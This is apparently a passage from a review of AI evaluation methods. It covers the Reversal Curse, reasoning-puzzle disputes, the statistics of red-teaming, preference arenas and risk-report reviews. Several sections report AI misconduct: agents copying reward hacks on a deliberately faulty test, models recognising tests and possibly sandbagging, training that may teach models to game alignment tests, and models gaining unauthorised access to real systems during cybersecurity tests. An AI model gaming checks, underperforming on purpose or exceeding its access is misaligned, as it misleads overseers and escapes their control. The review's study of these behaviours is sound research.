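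### The Reversal Curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) tested whether language models can do the same, after two of the researchers had noticed failures in an earlier project.

Real facts are a poor test because outsiders rarely know the order in which they appeared in a model's training data. Berglund and colleagues therefore used invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They gave GPT-3 extra training on 30 facts that always put the name first and 30 that always put the description first, with 30 wordings of each fact. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers then used new wordings to ask, in both directions, about the facts that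 had appeared in only one order.

When the description came before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description from the name 50.0% of the time and never gave the right name from the description. The 50.0% score is lower than 96.7% partly because a description is harder to match exactly.

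Several controls make this result convincing. A model might have learned the reversed fact too weakly to produce it, so Berglund and colleagues checked the probability the model gave to the correct name, which was no higher than for a random name from the training set. The failure persisted in different sizes of GPT-3, in a Llama model, and with a much larger set of facts. However, models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt. They could therefore make the inference, but training on a fact in one order did not let them recall it in the other.

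Berglund and colleagues also tested models on facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. GPT-4 might have been trained to avoid revealing personal information, so they repeated the test on Llama models without such training and found the same asymmetry. They consider this experiment tentative because they don't know what was in the training data.

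They propose that this happens because training rewards a model only for predicting what comes next. Training on a sentence that starts with "Uriah Hawthorne" strengthens the link from the name to the composition, but doesn't reward a link back to the name. Later work supports the idea that the training method matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, answered about 80% of reversed questions on one task, while Llama answered none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved results by training models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that even the whole internet may state them in only one order.

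These remedies may not teach models that if A is B, then B is A. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models learned to answer reversed questions only if training had explicitly required them to predict the name that answers them. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored the two directions as separate facts, whereas a person would learn a single fact.

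For the same reason, a newer model that can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may still have the reversal curse. Its training data may contain the fact in both orders, especially since so many people have written about this example. A proper retest would require training the new model on newly invented facts.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The Reversal Curse concerns what models remember, but a fiercer dispute began in 2025 over how well they reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, in *The Illusion of Thinking*. On an older mathematics test, these models did about as well as ordinary models given the same amount of computing, but they did clearly better on the 2024 AIME and had an even larger advantage on the 2025 edition. Either the newer problems needed more reasoning, or the older ones had leaked into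 the training data. People scored higher on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower, which suggests a leak.

Existing tests could not settle this, so the Apple researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as needed. A larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle.

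Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of DeepSeek's models. The non-reasoning versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on moderately hard ones. Both solved almost none of the hardest. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning versions began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

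In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiments for the models' failures. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), so a full list of moves fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens only for puzzles with at most 12 disks. Some models had stopped early and explained that the full list would be too long. River Crossing had a worse problem, because it has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and models had received zero for not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

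Shojaee and colleagues then removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse remained because it had started at seven or eight disks, well below the limit, as Lawsen acknowledges. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. A model that had only cut its answer short to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

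The program is harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues reply that solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. But it shows that the models had access to a correct method. They could not carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves, which is a narrower failing than being unable to reason.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. It easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair version is long but simple, because one pair can ferry each of the others across and row back, which takes 197 crossings. The number of moves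 is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the same model can pass one reasoning test and fail another with different demands.

A sudden collapse also doesn't mean that a model has stopped reasoning. Lawsen calculated that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation, which treats mistakes as independent, does not fit real results well. They propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula depends on a noise rate *r* and the number of plausible ways to go wrong. If that number is two, the chance of completing a task of length *c* is

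accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

With *r* at 1/40,000, accuracy is 98% at a length of 100, 63% at 200 and 22% at 400. The noise stays the same, but testing only lengths of 100 and 400 would make accuracy seem to collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It often fitted closely, but it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. A version that assumes errors build up differently fitted about equally well, so the fit alone doesn't establish the mechanism.

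*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The barrier at about eight disks was therefore not fundamental for such systems. The models tested did fail there, but their failures are weak evidence about the limits of AI reasoning in general.

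### How cheating spreads among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Vaid preregistered each experiment by recording its design, predictions and planned analysis before running it. This prevents a researcher from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.

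Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. Language models checked the suspected cases of cheating without being given the agent's experimental condition, a precaution much like testing Clever Hans with a questioner who doesn't know the answer.

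One sentence in the instructions seems to have caused most of the difference in cheating between Vaid's agents working alone and those in teams. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. But the team instructions also said that code would be labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it for agents in teams, 4 of 68 did.

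Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents might have taken the acceptance as permission, or the code might have shown them how to pass. Vaid tested this by keeping the cheat the same and changing its description in the record. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance mattered. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Both explanations are probably partly right.

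The effect sometimes carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted in the record.

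Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label changes, because Vaid did not control which other agents cheated. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

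The behavior also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments show that how a model behaves when tested alone can be a very poor predictor of how it behaves in a team. They don't establish how often deployed agents cheat, because every task was a programming problem with a deliberately faulty test.

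### Combining results and keeping them current

Experiments like these can identify causes that a benchmark score would not show, such as the one sentence in Vaid's instructions. But each requires new tests, which can introduce mistakes, such as the impossible river crossings. The results are also hard to combine because reversed facts, numbers of disks and rates of cheating have no common scale. A hospital could therefore read all three studies and still not know how its chatbot handles an unusual description of a heart attack. Burden and colleagues see this focus on narrow hypotheses as a major limitation of the paradigm.

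Another problem is that developers replace models quickly. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and 2026. The median age of the newest model in each publication more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell slightly in 2026. Of the 2026 publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the model, 97% came out after that successor. This figure leaves out publications on models with no known successor, so the share for all 2026 publications would be lower.

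Among journal articles with a known submission date that were out of date in this sense, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them, so faster peer review would not solve the problem. Preprints used models that were on average 109 days newer than those in journal submissions, after adjustment for the year and how Gabashvili found the papers.

The delay also varies with the kind of study. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. The most careful evidence about patients may therefore come from tests of older models.

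*Frontier Lag* estimated that the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But few papers said when they had run their tests, so most of the dates were estimates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

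*Frontier Lag* also reports that the gap is growing by about four points a year. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* suggests that such a trend may be an artefact, because the index's scale depends on a changing set of models. The audit found that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and this finding doesn't depend on the index.

These surveys mostly cover applied and comparative studies, and exploratory researchers can publish much sooner after a model's release. Shojaee and colleagues published in June 2025 on a Claude model released that February. But people still cite results long after the models are gone. The eight-disk threshold describes particular models and could change with the next release, while the explanation of the Reversal Curse may still apply to new models if developers keep training them to predict the next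 word.

Repeating an experiment is the surest way to check whether its finding holds, and exploratory experiments are often easy to repeat. Anyone can generate new Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and Berglund and colleagues released code that generates new fictitious celebrities. Testing a closed model for the Reversal Curse is harder, because its developer has to let outsiders train it.

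## Red teaming and safety evals

The hospital learned about the man with "a tight band round my ribs" only because a nurse happened to see the conversation. Red-teamers try to find such failures before patients encounter them. Their work makes up much of what Burden and colleagues classify as safety evals.

Red teaming and safety evals test for the worst case because an average can hide it, and because malicious users can keep trying until something works. If a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of failing on each attempt, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once.

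Testers can't try every possible message, and a property like "safe advice" is too vague to prove for all of them. Their search therefore gives only the worst result found so far, and the true worst case is at least as bad.

### Bad behaviour and dangerous abilities

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential early red-teaming exercise, an open-ended search for harmful behaviour. They instructed participants to "make the AI behave badly" and relied on the participants' judgement instead of giving worked examples, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026).

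Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and automated methods and found that they vary widely. The testers may be paid online workers, licensed professionals, security specialists or AI agents, and an exercise can last from thirty minutes to two weeks. One person may do everything, or separate people or programs may write the messages, judge the replies and report the results. The judge may mark each reply as harmful or not, or give it a score. Many teams report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful reply.

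Other safety evals test whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers give the model tasks that require the capability and compare its results with a threshold, which the developer should set in advance. They often switch off the product's safeguards first, because a refusal wouldn't show what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard in cybersecurity tests.

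The hospital mainly needs the open-ended search, while the developer of the general model behind its chatbot needs both. In a capability test, the worst case is the best performance anyone could get from the model, so a low score may be misleading if the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time.

### What a clean result can rule out

If a red-teamer gets the chatbot to tell a stroke patient to stay at home, and a colleague can reproduce it, the supplier can no longer claim that this never happens. The example doesn't show how often it happens, because red-teamers choose unusual messages. Finding no such failure is weaker evidence. It can't show that the failure is impossible, but it can put a likely upper limit on how common it is.

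Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the chatbot then has 100 million conversations, the result is compatible with up to 300,000 failures. There may be far fewer, or none, but the testers would need three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 100 failures.

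As with benchmark items that appear in several wordings, trials are rarely independent, because a model that handles one version of a prompt safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this. With families of *m* prompts and a correlation *ρ* between results in the same family, the effective number of trials is roughly

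*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For 1,000 prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, this gives an effective sample size of about 294. The upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1%, or up to a million failures in 100 million conversations. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation makes a test with no observed failures less informative.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted only the prompts. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were bad. Readers therefore can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response, which matters more for deployment than the share of prompts that can produce one.

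Conversations between a skilled red-teamer and a model are even less independent. If the red-teamer writes 100 messages and bases each on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a campaign that starts from scratch.

The limit also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 messages from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This gap is unsurprising because most users don't ask for anything harmful, and it doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. To check that, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. If red-teamers are good at finding failures, they should find them more often than ordinary users do, so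 their clean results may be more reassuring than the formula implies.

A search can also miss material that nobody realised was relevant. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had left out a set of records that turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

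### How much a clean benchmark can change a belief

Kaur uses the same reasoning to calculate an "evidential ceiling", the most that one result can change the odds between two hypotheses when the number of trials is limited. One hypothesis is that the failure rate is *p*, and the other is that it is half as high. A clean result on *n* independent prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

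((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If *p* is 1%, the formula gives 0.07, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 7%. If *p* is 0.1%, the formula gives 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. A judge that recognises more of the failures can raise the ceiling, but summarising the same results differently can't.

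A clean result at least halves the odds only if *p* is above about 1.4/*n*, or about 0.27% with 520 prompts. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest practical benchmark, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. Below that rate, developers need some other kind of evidence. Halving the odds is also a low standard for a catastrophic risk. With 520 prompts, a clean result reduces the odds tenfold only if *p* is above about 0.9%.

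The next table uses Kaur's figures to show how easily a benchmark can miss a rare failure.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts find no failure | Prompts needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur checked whether eight widely used test suites have enough prompts to measure low failure rates. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to test for a failure rate of 1%, but the largest has only 2,100, too few for a rate of 0.1%. The suites are worse at comparing models. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference is between 15% and 59%, depending on the suite. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

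Kaur's audit mainly examined the size of the suites, and it assumed failure rates instead of measuring them for each suite. The suites included XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit shows that suites this small can't rule out rare failures, but it doesn't show which suite is best.

Kaur also argues that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence of a low failure rate than a test with one. With 520 prompts, a failure rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average, and a rate of 0.5% between two and three. One failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it favours the lower rate, and no failures favours it more strongly. But if the question is whether the model can fail in this way at all, one reproduced failure shows that it can, while a test with no failures is only weak evidence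 that it can't.

A skilled red-teaming campaign can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign has a 90% chance of making an unsafe model fail and a 10% chance of making an acceptable one fail. If the campaign finds no failures, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match this when the failure rate is 0.1%. But if the campaign also had an 85% chance of making an acceptable model fail, finding no failures would lower the odds by only a third. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a red-teaming method can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

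Testers can find out how good their method is by trying it on a model they know has the problem. The hospital could plant a fault in one copy of the chatbot and see how often its red-teamers find it. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

### How instructions affect what red-teamers find

Red-teamers may also miss a failure because nobody asked them to look for it. Feffer and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by rewriting those from five real exercises. They made 45 versions, each naming psychological harm, physical harm or harm to people's autonomy at one of three levels of detail. A single AI model generated 100 attacks from each version and used them on five open models. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. Of the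 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a subcategory and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. Differences were larger for some kinds of harm and some models than these averages show. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, and the broadest worked best for the other two kinds. On GLM-5.2, one of the most heavily guarded models, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with narrower ones.

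Two honest teams could therefore reach quite different conclusions about GLM-5.2 if their instructions were worded differently. The team with broad instructions would not necessarily have found worse problems, because it could choose easier targets and the success rate doesn't distinguish mild harms from severe ones.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). Short and long instructions worked better than medium ones. The evidence for these effects is weaker because Feffer and colleagues compared a few source texts that also differed in other ways, rather than adding or removing examples and definitions separately.

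One red-teaming study concludes that instructions account for nearly as much of the variation in attack success as the choice of model. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. But asking about a different harm changes more than the wording. Other differences between the source texts shifted the odds by a factor of 1.16, not counting the effects of examples and definitions. The main patterns also appeared when a stronger commercial model did the attacking. No people took part, and human red-teamers may respond to instructions differently.

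The practical advice doesn't depend on the exact size of these effects. Feffer and colleagues recommend that teams publish their instructions, or at least describe them, because an exercise can't show the absence of harms that nobody looked for. If the hospital asks its red-teamers to look for dangerous advice about heart attacks and they find none, that is no evidence that the advice about children's fevers is safe.

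### Models that recognise a test

Red teaming and safety evals rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or deliberately do badly to hide a capability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic had an investigator review records of automated behavioural tests, using tools for reading a model's internal states. A judge then scored how much recognising the test had influenced the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models.

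Recognising a test could influence the model's choices in many ways, so the 43% figure doesn't mean that the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of whether recognition improves or worsens behaviour, or by how much. Researchers could measure this by giving the model the same tasks while varying the signs that they are tests.

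Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests, but it recognises 400 of them and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the other 600 are evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If it recognises every test, the results give no upper limit. The problem is worse if the most dangerous scenarios are the easiest to recognise. Kaur adds that a model might adopt one strategy whenever it detects a test, in which case thousands of trials would mostly reveal that strategy and more trials would add little.

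Sandbagging creates a similar problem for capability tests. A high score shows that the model can do the task, but a low score may mean that it lacks the ability or that it is deliberately underperforming. Testers can compare the score with the model's performance on harmless tasks that need similar skills. A model that writes excellent software but fails elementary hacking exercises may be sandbagging, although a gap in its training could also explain the difference.

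Training may weaken the evidence from safety evals even if a model never deliberately deceives anyone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the published tests of alignment, which check whether a model's goals and behaviour are what its developers intend. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

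### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies nevertheless have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and some ask outsiders to check their reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. The company previously rated this risk "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

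Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) had already raised this concern in March as its main disagreement with an earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, saying that recognition of tests might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

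Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

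The reviewers therefore accepted the company's conclusion but not much of its argument. An argument based on limited capabilities becomes weaker as later models become more capable. The same conclusion about those models would have to depend more on evidence of how they tend to behave, which is less reliable when models recognize that they are being tested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusions, but they couldn't search the company's records for evidence that had been left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions after it commented.

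METR had much more access for its review of another section, which covered the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting access similar to an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

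## Evaluation with human users

Evaluators have to involve ordinary users to find out how a system serves them, because most users, unlike red-teamers, want the system to work. A triage chatbot could withstand months of attacks and still be of little use to a patient who doesn't know which symptoms to mention. The simplest way to involve users is to ask which of two answers they prefer. Studies of whole conversations are further from a fixed test, and randomised trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a system, are the furthest.

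### Preference arenas

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known preference arena, a public website where anyone can compare language models. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor writes a message and sees two answers, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, they are tied or both are bad. The names appear only afterwards, so a model's reputation can't sway the vote.

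The site turns these votes into ratings with a formula from chess. If *d* is model A's rating minus model B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%. On *DSArena* (2026), a similar leaderboard for data analysis, the top two models were 133 points apart, so users should prefer the leader about 68% of the time.

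This is the simplest item response model, with an opponent in place of the test item. One unit of ability equals about 174 rating points.

Chatbot Arena at first used Elo ratings, which move points from the loser to the winner after every vote. In the code reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024), a win over an equally rated opponent moves two points. Because the ratings are updated one vote at a time, recent votes count for more than old ones, which suits a chess player who improves but not a model that stays the same. The site now uses the Bradley–Terry model, which keeps Elo's formula for the probability of a win but finds the ratings that make all the votes together most probable.

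An arena needs no answer key, and its users ask new questions every day, so developers can't simply train a model on the answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in a later paper also called *Chatbot Arena*, found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Since November 2025, the site has had a separate leaderboard for medicine and healthcare.

The hospital still couldn't use the ratings to choose a triage chatbot, because they only compare models with one another, and even the top-rated model may give bad advice. A voter who asks about a rash usually doesn't know what it is, and may prefer the more reassuring answer.

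### Who votes and what sways them

The French government runs its own arena, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that the rankings depend on who uses the site, what they ask and who chooses to take part. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured how much rankings depend on who votes. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, in groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns.

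On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Some of these differences are due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected the ranks about as much for ethnicity and politics as for age.

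All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and would benefit if evaluators stopped relying on volunteers. But their data are public, and the finding matters to a hospital whose patients are mostly older than the people who try chatbots for fun.

Participants called a tie only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when comparing the models on trust, ethics and safety. A vote is a poor way to find the safest chatbot, whether the safety ties arose because the models were equally safe in everyday conversations or because people can't judge safety from one conversation.

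Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, who helped to build the site, added style to the rating model:

P(A beats B) = σ(*β*A − *β*B + *γz*)

Here σ(*x*) is again 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), the *β*s are the strengths of the two models, *z* is a difference in style and *γ* is how much voters care about it. For length, *z* is based on the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. This ratio is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. Li and colleagues included headings, bold text and lists in the same way.

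Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The adjustment may go too far, however, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and the model may put down to length what voters actually liked about the content. They propose randomised experiments on style to separate the two. The operators later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

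Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons. When voting on these comparisons, people favoured the model on the left of the screen, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases.

### How much a ranking can bear

First place can depend on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the votes that most influenced the order. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In the two removed votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets are very unlikely under the rating formula, so each one has a large effect on the ratings.

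This is a worst case, since nobody would lose exactly those two votes by accident. It mainly shows that the top two were practically tied. The same search found that 17 of 109,892 basketball games decided which team ranked first in the NBA, yet few people would conclude that basketball results are meaningless. Changing the ranking from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and 80 carefully written questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. But MT-bench compared only six models, and they may have been further apart.

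Deliberate manipulation is a more practical worry. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking. The site has filtered out users with anomalous voting patterns since September 2025.

The rating model also assumes that one number per system predicts every contest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that this fails for closely related models. In 1.8 million votes, contests between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predicted, and contests between models from one company were 1.12 times as decisive. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. But a hospital deciding whether to accept its supplier's upgrade is comparing closely related models, and the ratings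 would understate how often users prefer the better version.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 such variants in the three months before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the same period. Developers could then publish only the score of the variant they chose to release.

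Publishing the best score from many variants of a model exaggerates its strength even if the variants are identical, because the highest score is usually too high by chance. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors too high, or 13 points. That would make an evenly matched model appear to win 52% of the time, a small gain that can still move it up several places in a crowded ranking.

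Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In the researchers' simulations, private testing raised scores by about 100 points with ten variants in one case and 50 points with 20 variants in another.

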